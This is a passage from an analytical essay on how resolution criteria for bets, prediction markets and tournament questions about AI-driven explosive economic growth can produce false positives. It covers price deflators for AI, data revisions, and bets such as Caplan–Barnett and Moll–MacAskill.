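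Most of the filters in earlier sections would not exclude this case. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, so it passes any population floor. The joined series rises above every earlier peak, so a clause about the previous peak would not exclude it either. Requiring two consecutive years of fast growth would exclude it, as it would have excluded Ireland. The simplest fix is to use the growth rate that the statistical office publishes, or to require that the figures for both years come from the same accounts.

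A single country's rebasing barely affects the world total. Nigeria's 2014 revision added about $240 billion, or roughly 0.3% of world output at the time. Rebasing matters far more for questions about a single industry. The 2025 revision raised the bureau's estimate for administrative and support services by 3,366%.

### Which year's prices

Real growth depends on which year's prices the statisticians use, and the choice matters most when one product's price collapses. Suppose an economy makes only computers and oranges. In the first year it produces 100 of each, at $1 apiece. In the second year it produces 1,000 computers at 10 cents each, while the output and price of oranges stay the same.

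People spend $100 on computers and $100 on oranges in both years, so nominal output doesn't grow. At first-year prices, output grows 450%, from $200 to $1,100. At second-year prices, it grows 82%, from $110 to $200. Growth is higher at first-year prices because each additional computer counts as a full dollar of output.

BEA used to value all years at the prices of one base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, written at the Federal Reserve Board, calculated what this method would give for US growth in 1998:

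| Base year for prices | US real growth in 1998 |
| --- | --- |
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Measured in 1970 prices, growth in an ordinary year passes a 30% threshold. Most of the effect comes from computers, whose quality-adjusted price had fallen enormously. Whelan notes that his figures understate the effect because he used broader categories of goods than BEA did.

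BEA switched in 1996 to chain-weighting, which calculates growth between each pair of neighbouring years using the prices of those two years, and then links the results. It uses a formula from the economist Irving Fisher:

growth factor = √(growth factor at the earlier year's prices × growth factor at the later year's prices)

For computers and oranges, this is √(5.5 × 1.82), or about 3.16, so the economy grows by 216%.

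In a less extreme version of the example, Charles Jones (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2002) supposed that computer output grows by 10% a year, orange output doesn't grow, and people always spend half their income on each. Growth measured at fixed prices gradually rises towards 10%, the rate for an economy that made only computers, while chain-weighted growth stays at 5%.

Chain-weighting therefore stops old prices from inflating growth by more each year, but it doesn't stop a single year's price collapse from producing a very high figure. Not every country uses it, and Nigeria's new accounts, for example, value output at 2019 prices. A question about "any country" could require chain-weighted growth, or a base year no more than five years old, in line with the UN Statistical Commission's recommendation to rebase every five years.

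Chain-weighting makes it harder to separate AI from the rest of the economy because the real parts no longer add up to the real total. Whelan shows that subtracting real computer output from real GDP makes the rest of the economy seem to grow more slowly than it did. Subtracting real AI output in the same way would exaggerate AI's contribution to growth.

### A deflator for AI

AI is now the product whose price is collapsing. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, that "AI GDP" in the United States grew by about 2,600% in 2024 and again in 2025. They define AI GDP as the value created by AI computation, minus inputs such as electricity and labour. In current dollars, it grew by about 145%, from $102 billion in 2024 to $251 billion in 2025, and the rest of the 2025 growth comes from quality adjustment.

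Korinek and McKelvey's price index for inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers, tracks the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. At constant performance, the price per token (a fragment of a word) fell by about 97% a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an equivalent answer fell by less, about 94%. A dollar therefore bought roughly 16 times as much each year. Spending on computation grew about 2.4-fold a year, so real inference output grew about 39-fold. Training output grew more slowly because, by their estimate, better algorithms only tripled what a given amount of computation could achieve each year.

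Much of this rests on assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey had little data on how companies divide their computation between training and inference, so they assumed an equal split. They also say the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. If a model's score rises but its users get no more work done, the index still records an improvement.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that quality-adjusted prices fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. His index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model at each level. His matched-model index, which follows the price of each existing model and misses improvements that arrive as new models, fell by only about 7% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses that kind of index for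 software in its consumer price index.

The next table applies each index to the same 142% growth in spending on AI computation in 2025. The first two growth rates are calculated from Zhu's price changes, and the third is Korinek and McKelvey's own.

| Price index | Annual price change | Real growth in AI inference, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu, matched models | −7% | about 160% |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | −40% | about 300% |
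| Korinek and McKelvey | −94% | 3,754% |

Zhu's own estimate also depends heavily on which benchmarks he uses. Dropping six that may have leaked into training data hardly changes the ranking of models, but it shrinks the estimated price decline by more than half under two of his three statistical methods. He can't establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell at all.

How much such a deflator would lift GDP depends on which prices are used as weights. US output is about $30 trillion, so AI GDP was roughly 0.35% of it in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. If all AI GDP counted as final output and grew by Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of 2,658% in 2025, while nothing else grew, total output would rise by about 9% at 2024 prices, 0.8% at 2025 prices and about 5% under Fisher's formula. If statisticians recalculated the weights every quarter instead of every year, the rise would be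 about 2%. Korinek and McKelvey put the upper bound at an extra two percentage points of US growth in 2024 and four in 2025.

The effect would increase quickly with AI's share of spending. If AI made up a steady 3% of US output and its real output grew 27-fold in a year, Fisher's formula with annual weights would put economy-wide growth at 35%, enough to meet a 30% threshold even if nominal spending on everything, including AI, had not changed. With quarterly weights, the figure would be about 12%.

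Official GDP is far from this for now. Most AI output is an intermediate good, which a firm uses to make something else. If statisticians decide that the firm received more AI for its money, they raise both the AI industry's real output and the firm's real inputs, and the two cancel out. The adjustment can raise real GDP only when the AI reaches final buyers, as a consumer service, an export or an investment. Statistical agencies also apply quality adjustments cautiously. According to Korinek and McKelvey, quality-adjusted price falls of 20–30% a year already count as outliers.

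But agencies do change their methods. *America's Economy Was Bigger Than We Thought*, from the economics newsletter Apricitas, reported that BEA introduced new quality adjustments for cloud computing prices in 2023. If an agency adopted an aggressive AI deflator, growth could cross a threshold because of AI, in a sense, but without the broad economic change that the threshold was meant to detect. A question could exclude growth that comes from price methods introduced after it opened, but resolving it would then require the agency to publish how much difference the new method made.

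A question about the AI sector itself should use the sector's nominal share of GDP. Korinek and McKelvey put real AI GDP for 2025 at $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars, more than the whole US economy produced. Jones warned in 2002 that the ratio of a sector's real output to real GDP can exceed one if the sector's prices fall fast enough. A question about whether AI will exceed 50% of GDP could resolve "yes" on real figures even though the nominal share is 0.8%.

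### Which release counts

Revisions can change the level of output as well as its growth rate. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis makes its largest revisions about every five years. According to Apricitas, the 2023 revision raised the level of US GDP by 1.7% and increased cumulative real growth since the start of 2019 from 5.6% to 6.3%.

Mixing releases can create spurious growth, just as joining old and rebased accounts can. If an economy grows by 2.5% and a revision raises its level by 1.7%, comparing last year's figure from the old release with this year's from the new one gives growth of 4.2%. Questions that compare output with a previous peak are especially prone to this mistake, because the resolver may have recorded the peak years earlier. The criteria should require the peak and the current level to come from the same release.

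Question writers also need to say which release of the data settles the question. The first release settles it quickly but can be far off, as it was for Ireland in 2025. A later one gives better data but delays forecasters' scores or payouts. If the question asks for "the latest available figure", the answer depends on the day someone checks. The World Bank replaces old values in its database when a country revises its accounts, so a resolver who checks late may need an archived copy to see what the table showed on the deadline.

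Without a rule on revisions, a revision can also reopen a resolved question. Suppose growth for 2030 is first published as 29.6%, so a question with a 30% threshold resolves "no", and two years later the figure is revised to 30.3%. Forecasters who predicted "yes" would have a fair complaint, but if revisions can always overturn a result, no result is ever final. BEA was still revising its figures for 2020 in 2026.

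A workable compromise is to use the first figure that the source publishes at least a year after the period ends, and to ignore all later changes. This leaves time for the ordinary early revisions and sets a date for settling the question. Some wagers already address the problem. The bet between Moll and MacAskill has a rule on revisions, and Barnett's question lets him reject a source.

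## Bets and tournament questions whose criteria never mention AI

Since 2023, people who disagree about AI have bet several hundred thousand dollars on growth figures. They explain their positions by arguing about AI, but the bets depend only on output and, in one case, energy use, so growth from any cause could decide them.

### Barnett's 130% threshold

Matthew Barnett has asked traders on Manifold, with three different deadlines, whether real gross world product in any single year will exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Traders have put the chance at 25% before 2035, 36% before 2040 and 45% before 2043. The required 30% increase matches the threshold in Davidson's definition of "explosive growth", although that definition doesn't mention an earlier peak.

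The criteria accept figures from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or another "highly credible institution". The figures must be adjusted for inflation, and Barnett can exclude a source if he thinks its numbers are unreliable.

Growth has to pass 30% in only one of these sources. If the World Bank reported 28%, the IMF 29% and the UN 31%, the UN figure would be enough for a "yes". A boom that is stronger in some countries than in others could well produce such a spread, because the institutions can weight countries at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity. The criteria could guard against a single outlying figure by requiring two sources to agree or by naming one source in advance.

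The criteria also don't specify which exchange rates to use. A compiler could adjust world output for American inflation and still convert other currencies at each year's rate. If every economy grew by 3% with the same inflation, all other currencies would have to gain about 35% against the dollar in a year to push the total past the threshold. That is far-fetched, and Barnett could use his judgement to reject the figure, but the criteria don't require him to.

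In July 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet real money on the other side. Under the terms in his *Explosive Growth Bet*, if real gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by 1 January 2043, Caplan pays Barnett what $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 share index on 27 July 2023 is then worth. Otherwise Barnett pays Caplan the value of $500 invested on the same day. They chose shares because $2,000 in cash would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett is right. The bet lapses if either man dies first.

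Barnett risks one unit to win four, so he breaks even if the chance of a "yes" is 20%. Forecasters disagree about whether he or Caplan has the better side. On Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), 43 forecasters gave Caplan an 85% chance, which leaves 15% for Barnett. The traders who put the chance of a "yes" at 45% were forecasting practically the same event.

Both men's reasons are about AI. Barnett argues that companies can make computers much faster than people can raise children, and that copying software costs very little, so a workforce of AIs could expand quickly and improve itself as it grew. Caplan replies that bottlenecks will hold back this expansion, especially political ones, since builders can wait a decade for permits. He asks how output is supposed to "more than double in a year", though he would lose the bet at just 30% growth.

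Neither of them discusses a boom caused by something other than AI, and there is little need to for the world as a whole. World output in 2021 was only 3.3% above its previous peak, and Guyana's oil and Ireland's patents add very little to the total. The other possible causes are mostly unusual, such as a new technology other than AI or a long global slump followed by a very abrupt return to trend.

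The deadline could cause more trouble than any of these. The bet requires output to pass the threshold "by January 1, 2043", but nobody will know the figure for 2042 on that day. Barnett's market covers any year before 2043, so 2042 clearly counts there. Barnett has said that the market is the subject of the bet, which suggests that he and Caplan would count 2042 in the bet too. Written confirmation would still be better, because if AI does bring explosive growth, the first 30% figure is as likely to come in 2042 as in any other year.

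### The Sanders bet and world energy use

Earlier that summer, Barnett had made a similar bet with Ted Sanders, who sees very little chance that AI will greatly accelerate growth by 2043. Barnett wins if either real gross world product or world primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. Primary energy is energy as people first capture it, such as coal, crude oil or sunlight, before they turn it into electricity or petrol.

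The terms give no reason for the energy condition. It may be there to catch a boom that the output figures miss. If AIs ran new factories whose products hardly appeared in any country's national accounts, the factories would still need power.

For false positives, though, a second route to "yes" can only add to the risk. Let A be the event that something other than AI lifts output past the threshold, and B the event that something other than AI lifts energy use past it. Then

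P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the output condition (A) is met without AI, a 2% chance that the other condition (B) is, and a 0.5% chance that both are. A bet on output alone has a 1% risk of a false positive. The risk rises to 2.5% if meeting either condition is enough, and falls to 0.5% if both are required.

A breakthrough in fusion or a very fast expansion of solar power could raise energy use without AI, although a 30% rise in a year would take an extraordinary amount of construction. A change in statistical convention could also raise the reported figure. Some compilers count a unit of electricity from wind or solar as one unit of primary energy, while others count the fuel that a power station would have burned to produce it, which is about two and a half units. If wind and solar made up 20 of every 100 units under the first convention, switching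 to the second would turn the 20 into 50 and the total into 130. Their share is much smaller today, but the bet runs until 2043, and the terms that Caplan quotes don't specify a data source for energy use.

If the bet joined its output and energy conditions with "and", the energy condition would instead serve as a check on the output figure. Joules don't depend on exchange rates or on which year's prices statisticians use, so a jump in output that came only from a change of method would fail the energy test. But a real AI boom might fail it too, if most of the new output were software, research and other things that take little energy to produce, so Barnett would probably not have accepted this version at the same odds.

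Sanders's position is also slightly worse than Caplan's. Both bet at four to one, with Sanders risking the value of $4,000 in an S&P 500 fund against Barnett's $1,000. But any growth in world output that would make Caplan lose would make Sanders lose too, and Sanders can also lose on energy. He should have asked for slightly better odds.

### The forecasting tournament that defined AI by a growth rate

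In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people spent four months forecasting catastrophes and related events. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on shorter-range questions, and 89 were experts on AI or other subjects such as nuclear war or pandemics. One question was whether, by 2100, world real GDP in any year would exceed 115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year.

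The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, so for long-range questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of good forecasters will answer. Participants also worked in teams and wrote out their reasons.

After the tournament, the institute sent participants a follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023. It repeated the growth question for 2100 and also asked for the probability of transformative AI by 2070. The survey's definition of transformative AI didn't mention AI and covered any case in which world output passed the same 115% mark.

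The table gives the median answers that Hadshar and the institute reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). The last column covers only participants who also took the survey.

| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 (survey) | Growth above 15% by 2100 (survey) | Growth above 15% by 2100 (tournament) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% | 2.75% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% | 16.9% |
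| AI experts | 15% | 5% | 25% |

The two survey columns can't both be right. If world output passes the threshold by 2070, it has also passed it by 2100, so the probability for 2100 must be at least as high as the probability for 2070. But in every group, the median for 2100 was lower.

If every respondent had given 2100 at least as high a probability as 2070, the median could not have fallen, because raising some answers and leaving the rest unchanged cannot lower a median. So if the same people answered both questions, at least one person in each group contradicted themselves by giving 2100 a lower probability than 2070. The number of respondents was the same for both questions (78 superforecasters, 58 experts and 23 AI experts). The medians don't prove that more than one person per group did this. But one person could lower the AI experts' median from 15% to 5% only if the other answers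 were split into two clusters with nothing in between, so it seems much likelier that several did.

Hadshar notes that the forecasters' views "appear inconsistent" but doesn't offer a cause for this particular gap. A plausible explanation is that the wording of the questions affected the answers. "Transformative AI by 2070" may have led people to think about how fast AI is improving. They may have given a lower probability for "GDP above 115% of its previous peak" because it led them to think about the economic record, in which nothing of the kind has ever happened. This mistake would be closely related to the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate an event with a vivid cause as more likely than the same event with no cause given.

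Other answers in the survey also changed with the wording. About 26% of the superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among experts the figures were 36% and 61%, and the two extra years can't account for these differences.

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the survey period, doesn't explain the gap either, since both probabilities came from the same survey. Carelessness may explain part of it, because nobody was scoring the survey and respondents had no teammates to point out mistakes. The institute could have tested the label's effect by giving half the respondents the definition without the words "transformative AI".

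If the label did drive the answers, the superforecasters' 3.8% mixes two quantities. It is higher than the probability they would have given if asked only about 15% growth by 2070, and lower than their probability of AI that changes the world, since they put AGI by 2070 at 13%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. Taken at face value, the medians imply that if AGI arrived by 2070, the chance of a 15% year by then would be at most 3.8/13, or about 29%. Yet the 3.8% is easy to quote as "superforecasters see a 3.8% chance of transformative AI".

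The wording is looser than Barnett's. It specifies real GDP and a previous peak, which deals with inflation and rebounds, but the growth question as Hadshar gives it has no data source. The threshold is also half as high, so statistical artifacts come much closer to reaching it. In 1973, world output in dollars rose by 22%. Adjusting only for US inflation, which was about 6%, would have given "real" growth of about 15%, right at the threshold. Actual real growth was 6.4%.

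The phrase "highest GDP reported in any full prior year" has a similar weakness, because it could mean the figure that statisticians published at the time. The resolver would then compare an old release with a new one. With world growth of 3.5% at purchasing power parity, an upward revision of 11% would be enough for a "yes". The 2007 revision was nearly that large, but downward.

These forecasts are four years old, and people have learned a lot about AI since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026 in which a standing panel gave timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario. The panel answered separate questions about AI's overall impact on the United States.

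### Four times or half of 2024 output

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that arose from their disagreement about AI. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Caplan expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

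Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The sums rise with consumer prices. Karnofsky risks one dollar to win five, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six, or about 17%.

Reaching four times the 2024 level in twenty years takes average growth of

4^(1/20) − 1 = 7.2% a year

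The highest annual growth rate since 1960 was 6.6%, in 1964, and the world economy would have to average more than that for two decades. At 3% a year, output in 2044 would be only 1.8 times its 2024 level.

The longer the economy grows at its usual rate, the harder both halves of the bet become to meet. In the table, output grows by 3% a year from 2024 until the year in the first column.

| Ordinary growth until | Growth needed each year from then to 2044 | Immediate fall needed to reach half of 2024 output |
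| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 7.2% | 50% |
| 2029 | 8.6% | 57% |
| 2034 | 11.5% | 63% |
| 2039 | 20.8% | 68% |
| 2042 | 53.3% | 71% |

Karnofsky could therefore lose the bet even if AI transformed the economy. Suppose that growth stays at 3% until 2041 and then jumps to 30%, the top of Cotra's range for transformative AI, for three years. Output in 2044 would be about 3.6 times its 2024 level, too little for Karnofsky to win. He would win if growth held steady at 8% from now on, although no single year would come close to Barnett's threshold.

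The upper condition depends on the level of output after twenty years, so short booms hardly affect it. A rebound adds nothing once output is back on trend, and a statistical revision raises the level only once. Even if a revision added 10% to measured world output, growth would still have to average 6.7% a year. Some countries, including China, have grown faster than that for decades, but the world as a whole never has.

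Karnofsky would also win if world output halved, which an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a large asteroid could cause without any help from AI. He describes the bet as an attempt to capture "Stuff is going to get extremely crazy (due to AI)", but the winning condition doesn't mention AI. He also believes that his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period of human history. That is a fair argument that something unprecedented would have to happen for him to win, but it doesn't show that the cause would be AI. Someone who takes nuclear war seriously and expects little from AI might want Karnofsky's side of the bet.

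The most unusual term is that Caplan judges whether output has met the condition "conceptually, as opposed to officially". If he is no longer able to, one of three named substitutes decides instead. This removes most of the statistical false positives, because Caplan could decide that the world hadn't really produced as much as a total inflated by exchange rates or a new price index suggested.

However, the clause is there mainly to help Karnofsky. Caplan has promised to count "weird" production that official figures leave out, such as things that autonomous AIs build in outer space and that no human makes, buys or uses. This removes one way an AI boom could go unrecorded, but such production would be hard to value. National accountants add up different goods by their prices, and things that nobody buys have no price. If machines in orbit made a trillion copies of some object, Caplan would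 have to decide what the objects were worth, and he could defend almost any answer.

Caplan is also judging a bet he could lose. The terms partly make up for this with a low bar, because Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that output met one of the conditions. Caplan remarks on how much Karnofsky is trusting him. This arrangement works between two people who know each other's reputations and have $6,000 between them at stake. Strangers betting more money would probably not agree to it.

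### The Moll–MacAskill bet

On 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll used X to propose a bet about American growth. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested terms the same day, and they agreed on the odds the next day. Under the written agreement, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year, measured from the previous peak, by the end of 2033. Despite the title, the growth doesn't have to come from AI. The winning condition mentions AI only in a clause about how to count the population.

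MacAskill staked $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The odds are four to one, as in Barnett's bets, so the break-even probability is 20%. All the amounts rise with consumer prices. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other large risks.

By 1 September, the pot had grown from $300,000 to $425,000, according to a post by Moll reproduced in Smith's *Roundup #88* (2026). The economist Alex Imas had joined Moll's side, and Albanie, Imas's colleague at Google DeepMind, had raised his stake on the other. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cited the economist Arnold Kling as saying that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill and the economist Robin Hanson was backing Moll.

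The terms are the most careful of the four texts, and most of the care has gone into measurement.

Under the peak clause, the bettors compare each quarter's output per person with the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Four quarters of about 3.6% growth are therefore enough for the required 15% rise, and they can start at any time of year. If the peak could be as recent as the previous quarter, output per person would have to jump by 15% in three months. The comparison uses levels of output, so a high annualised growth rate for a single quarter is not enough to win.

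Moll wanted the clause so that a rebound like the one after COVID-19 wouldn't count. That rebound would have been too small to reach 15% anyway, so the clause protects Moll against rebounds from deeper slumps. It would still count ordinary growth that a slump had delayed, but the deadline almost rules this out. Output per person on a 2% trend takes about seven years to rise by 15%, so the economy would have to slump almost immediately, stay below its old peak until late 2032 and then catch up with its earlier trend within a year.

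MacAskill asked for a clause saying that only human beings count as part of the population. Without it, if statisticians ever counted AI systems too, output per person could collapse even as total output soared, because there might be billions of AIs. The clause keeps the fast-growth side from losing because of a definition, but it doesn't affect the risk of false positives.

A threshold for output per person could also be met through a fall in population. If output stayed the same, the population would have to shrink by 13% in a year. Anything that killed that many people so quickly would surely reduce output too, so the threshold is unlikely to be met this way.

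The bet uses a single BEA data series. MacAskill's side wins as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions can't undo the win. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the BEA's third estimate for that quarter, which normally comes about three months after the quarter ends.

Settling the bet as soon as the BEA publishes a high enough figure is quick, but it favours MacAskill's side. Suppose the BEA first puts growth in some quarter of 2029 at 14%, then revises it to 16% in 2032. MacAskill's side would win on the revision. If the BEA had first published 16% and later cut it to 14%, MacAskill's side would already have won. Upward revisions can therefore turn a loss into a win for MacAskill's side until early 2034, when the BEA first publishes a figure for the last quarter of 2033, while downward revisions come too late to help Moll.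 The band for close calls, half a percentage point on either side of 15%, is also narrow. The BEA's estimate of the fall in output in the spring of 2020 has changed by about 1.6 percentage points since its first release, even before annualising, which is about three times that margin.

A neutral arbiter decides any dispute, for example if the BEA stops publishing the series. The parties haven't chosen one yet.

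Their choice of country and series helps prevent a spurious result as much as any of these clauses. The United States is too large for an oilfield or a few relocated patents to matter. The extra GDP that Ireland recorded in 2015 would be about a quarter of one per cent of American output. The BEA measures American output in dollars, so no exchange rates or purchasing power estimates are needed. Because each release contains the whole series, the peak and the new figure come from the same accounts.

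War is one of two routes that remain open. In each of the years 1941, 1942 and 1943, American output per person grew by more than 15% from a record level, and the terms would not exclude a repeat. A repeat by 2033 is unlikely because the country has far fewer unemployed people to mobilise than it had in 1940.

Moll could also lose because of a change in how the BEA adjusts for the falling price of AI. Once AI made up a few per cent of American output, a price index that fell steeply enough could lift measured growth past 15%, even in a year when Americans' spending had hardly changed. Whether this would count as a false positive is debatable, since AI would be involved. The terms don't cover changes of method, and an arbiter might well rule that the official figure stands.

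### The case for leaving AI out

The Moll–MacAskill bet took about two days to negotiate in public. The parties might never have finished if they had also needed to agree on how much of the growth AI must cause and who would measure it. Under the agreed terms, anyone can check the outcome by downloading one column of numbers and doing one division. Neither party has to trust the other's judgement, which matters when there is no escrow and payment depends on the bettors' honour.

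People can also dispute the cause of growth long after it happens. Economists still disagree about how much the American economy really grew in 1942, let alone why. If output per person rose by 16% in 2032, a bettor who owed $200,000 would have a strong incentive to look for a study that credited half of the rise to something other than AI.

Each extra clause gives the losing side more to argue about. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* records the prediction-market slang "rulescuck" for someone who foresaw what would happen but lost on a technicality in the resolution criteria. One of its examples is a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be out of power in Iran. He would count as out if he resigned, was detained or was otherwise "prevented from fulfilling his duties", with "a consensus of credible reporting" as the main source. Reasonable people can disagree about each of those phrases much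 more easily than about whether a figure of 15.8 exceeds a threshold of 15.

Even simple terms can contain mistakes. The Sanders bet values its stakes at the closing price on 1 July 2023, a Saturday, when the American stock exchanges were closed. Two bettors acting in good faith could easily agree to use Friday's price instead, but they would find it harder to settle a disagreement about what caused an economic boom.

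Using only a growth number also has a drawback, since a bettor can be right about AI and still lose because of a war. How much this matters depends on how likely the bettor thinks the event is in the first place. Both sides of the Moll–MacAskill bet clearly see it as a question about AI. Smith observes that those betting on fast growth are mostly AI researchers and those betting against it are mostly economists, and that 15% is far above even the 5.3% growth that AI experts have forecast. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) treats both sides as sincere and favors Moll's side.

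Moll's own reasons concern AI's effect on the economy. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They accept that a standard growth model can produce such rates once machines replace labour throughout the economy. In practice, they argue, automation would have to be fast and reach nearly every industry, people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, and AI would have to speed up research without also causing destructive cyberattacks, all at once. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, and note that even 4.7% a year doubles output in 15 years. They add that GDP may not fully capture how AI makes people better off.

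At odds of four to one, the bettors can ignore wars and changes of statistical method. If the chance of a non-AI boom large enough to settle the bet is half a percentage point, the break-even probability for AI alone falls from 20% to 19.5%, which wouldn't change anyone's decision to bet. But the superforecasters put the chance of 15% world growth in a year at about 3%, and half a percentage point would be a sixth of that.

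## Questions that require AI to be the cause

An attribution clause requires AI to have caused the growth before a question can resolve "yes". One such clause can exclude wars, oilfields and relocated patents, along with causes the question's author never thought of. The drawback is that whoever resolves the question then has to decide why an economy grew.

### A market on growth "due to AI"

In 2025 a Manifold user opened the market *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* after reading in The Economist that AI might raise annual growth to 20–30%. The user considered growth that fast a sign of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A developed country's output has to grow by more than 20% in at least one year through 2030. "Developed" means a score above 0.80 on the UN's Human Development Index and a population of more than two million. Seven traders put the chance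 at 26%.

Guyana and the Maldives fail both filters, and Libya fails the first. Kuwait and Qatar now pass both. If a blockade cut either country's output by a fifth and exports resumed the next year, the rebound alone would be 25%. The question also omits the word "real", so nominal growth could count. Argentina and Turkey pass both filters, and inflation has pushed their nominal growth far above 20% in recent years. A resolver would have to rely on common sense or the words "due to AI" to exclude them.

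A note to future resolvers, which the author labelled as AI-generated, explains how to judge the cause. Resolvers should wait for full-year data and for "reasonable attribution analysis" from bodies such as the OECD, IMF or World Bank, or for a consensus among economists. If the cause is unclear or disputed, they should consider leaving the market unresolved and alerting Manifold's moderators. The note also says it is "implausible that anything other than AI could increase GDP this much". The author's own description includes a similar premise, that no developed nation has ever grown by 20–30% in a year.

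Ireland is a counterexample to both premises because it passed both filters in 2015, when relocated patents lifted its growth to about 25%. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a survey that ended in early 2026, some economists made the more careful claim that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Ireland's single year doesn't refute that claim, but the market requires only one year of such growth.

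Suppose the market had been open in July 2016, when Ireland published its figure. A resolver who trusted the note's last sentence, about implausible causes, would have chosen "yes". The attribution clause would have led to the correct answer, "no", only if the resolver had ignored that sentence and waited for Eurostat and Ireland's own statisticians to explain that multinationals had moved assets.

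A question that requires growth to be "due to AI" doesn't specify how AI must be involved. If an AI company moved its models to an Irish subsidiary in 2029 and Irish GDP rose by 22%, an OECD economist could truthfully write that AI assets had driven Ireland's growth. The question would then probably resolve "yes", even if nobody anywhere had produced anything extra.

Leaving disputed cases unresolved also distorts the price, because people will argue about the cause only if growth passes 20%. Suppose there is a 10% chance of that. In half of those cases AI is clearly responsible, and in the other half economists disagree and the market never resolves. The market then resolves in 95% of all cases, and it resolves "yes" in 5 out of those 95, or 5.3%. If AI was responsible in most of the disputed cases too, the true probability is closer to 10%.

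Manifold's *Will AGI cause US nominal GDP to at least double* has a causal title, but its criteria only compare US nominal GDP in 2035 with that in 2025. Doubling in ten years takes nominal growth of 7.2% a year, which an economy with 2.5% real growth would reach with 4.6% inflation. US nominal GDP more than doubled in the 1970s, mostly through inflation. The traders' 47% probability is therefore partly a forecast of inflation.

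### Growth that follows human-level AI

A question can avoid judging causes by requiring the growth to come after an AI milestone. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks whether world output will grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI is developed. Matthew Barnett, who also made the bets with Caplan and Sanders, wrote the question. In October 2025 the forecast was 58%, from 174 forecasters.

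Once people agree on when human-level AI arrived, the resolver only has to look up 15 growth figures. The limited window also reduces the risk of a false positive. If something other than AI pushed world growth past 30% once in a thousand years on average, the chance of a false positive would be about 7.7% over 80 years and 1.5% over 15. The real risk may be higher, because the years after human-level AI could be unusually turbulent, and growth from a war or a rebound would count just as much as growth from AI.

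Requiring the growth to come after human-level AI can also exclude growth that AI did cause. Another Metaculus question asks when world output will first exceed every previous year's by 25%, measured in years before or after AGI arrives. The central forecast is 3.4 years after, but the range around it starts 1.6 years before. If weaker AI caused a boom that faded before human-level AI arrived, Barnett's question could resolve "no".

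The outcome then depends on how the question defines the milestone. In the Manifold market *When AI has achieved AGI, will U.S. nominal GDP at least double*, the trigger is a "widely recognized" announcement that AI has either reached AGI or passed the Turing test. These are very different, and many people would say that chatbots can already pass for human in conversation. The ten-year count starts from the first full calendar year after the declaration. If the declaration comes in January 2030, the baseline is output in 2031, so two years of growth after the milestone raise the baseline instead of counting towards the doubling.

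### Forecasts conditional on an AI scenario

Forecasters can also describe several possible AI futures and say how fast the economy would grow in each. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the working paper behind the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Respondents forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and also without any scenario. They then estimated the probability of each scenario.

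In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Since real progress may be fast in some areas and slow in others, respondents forecast which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match.

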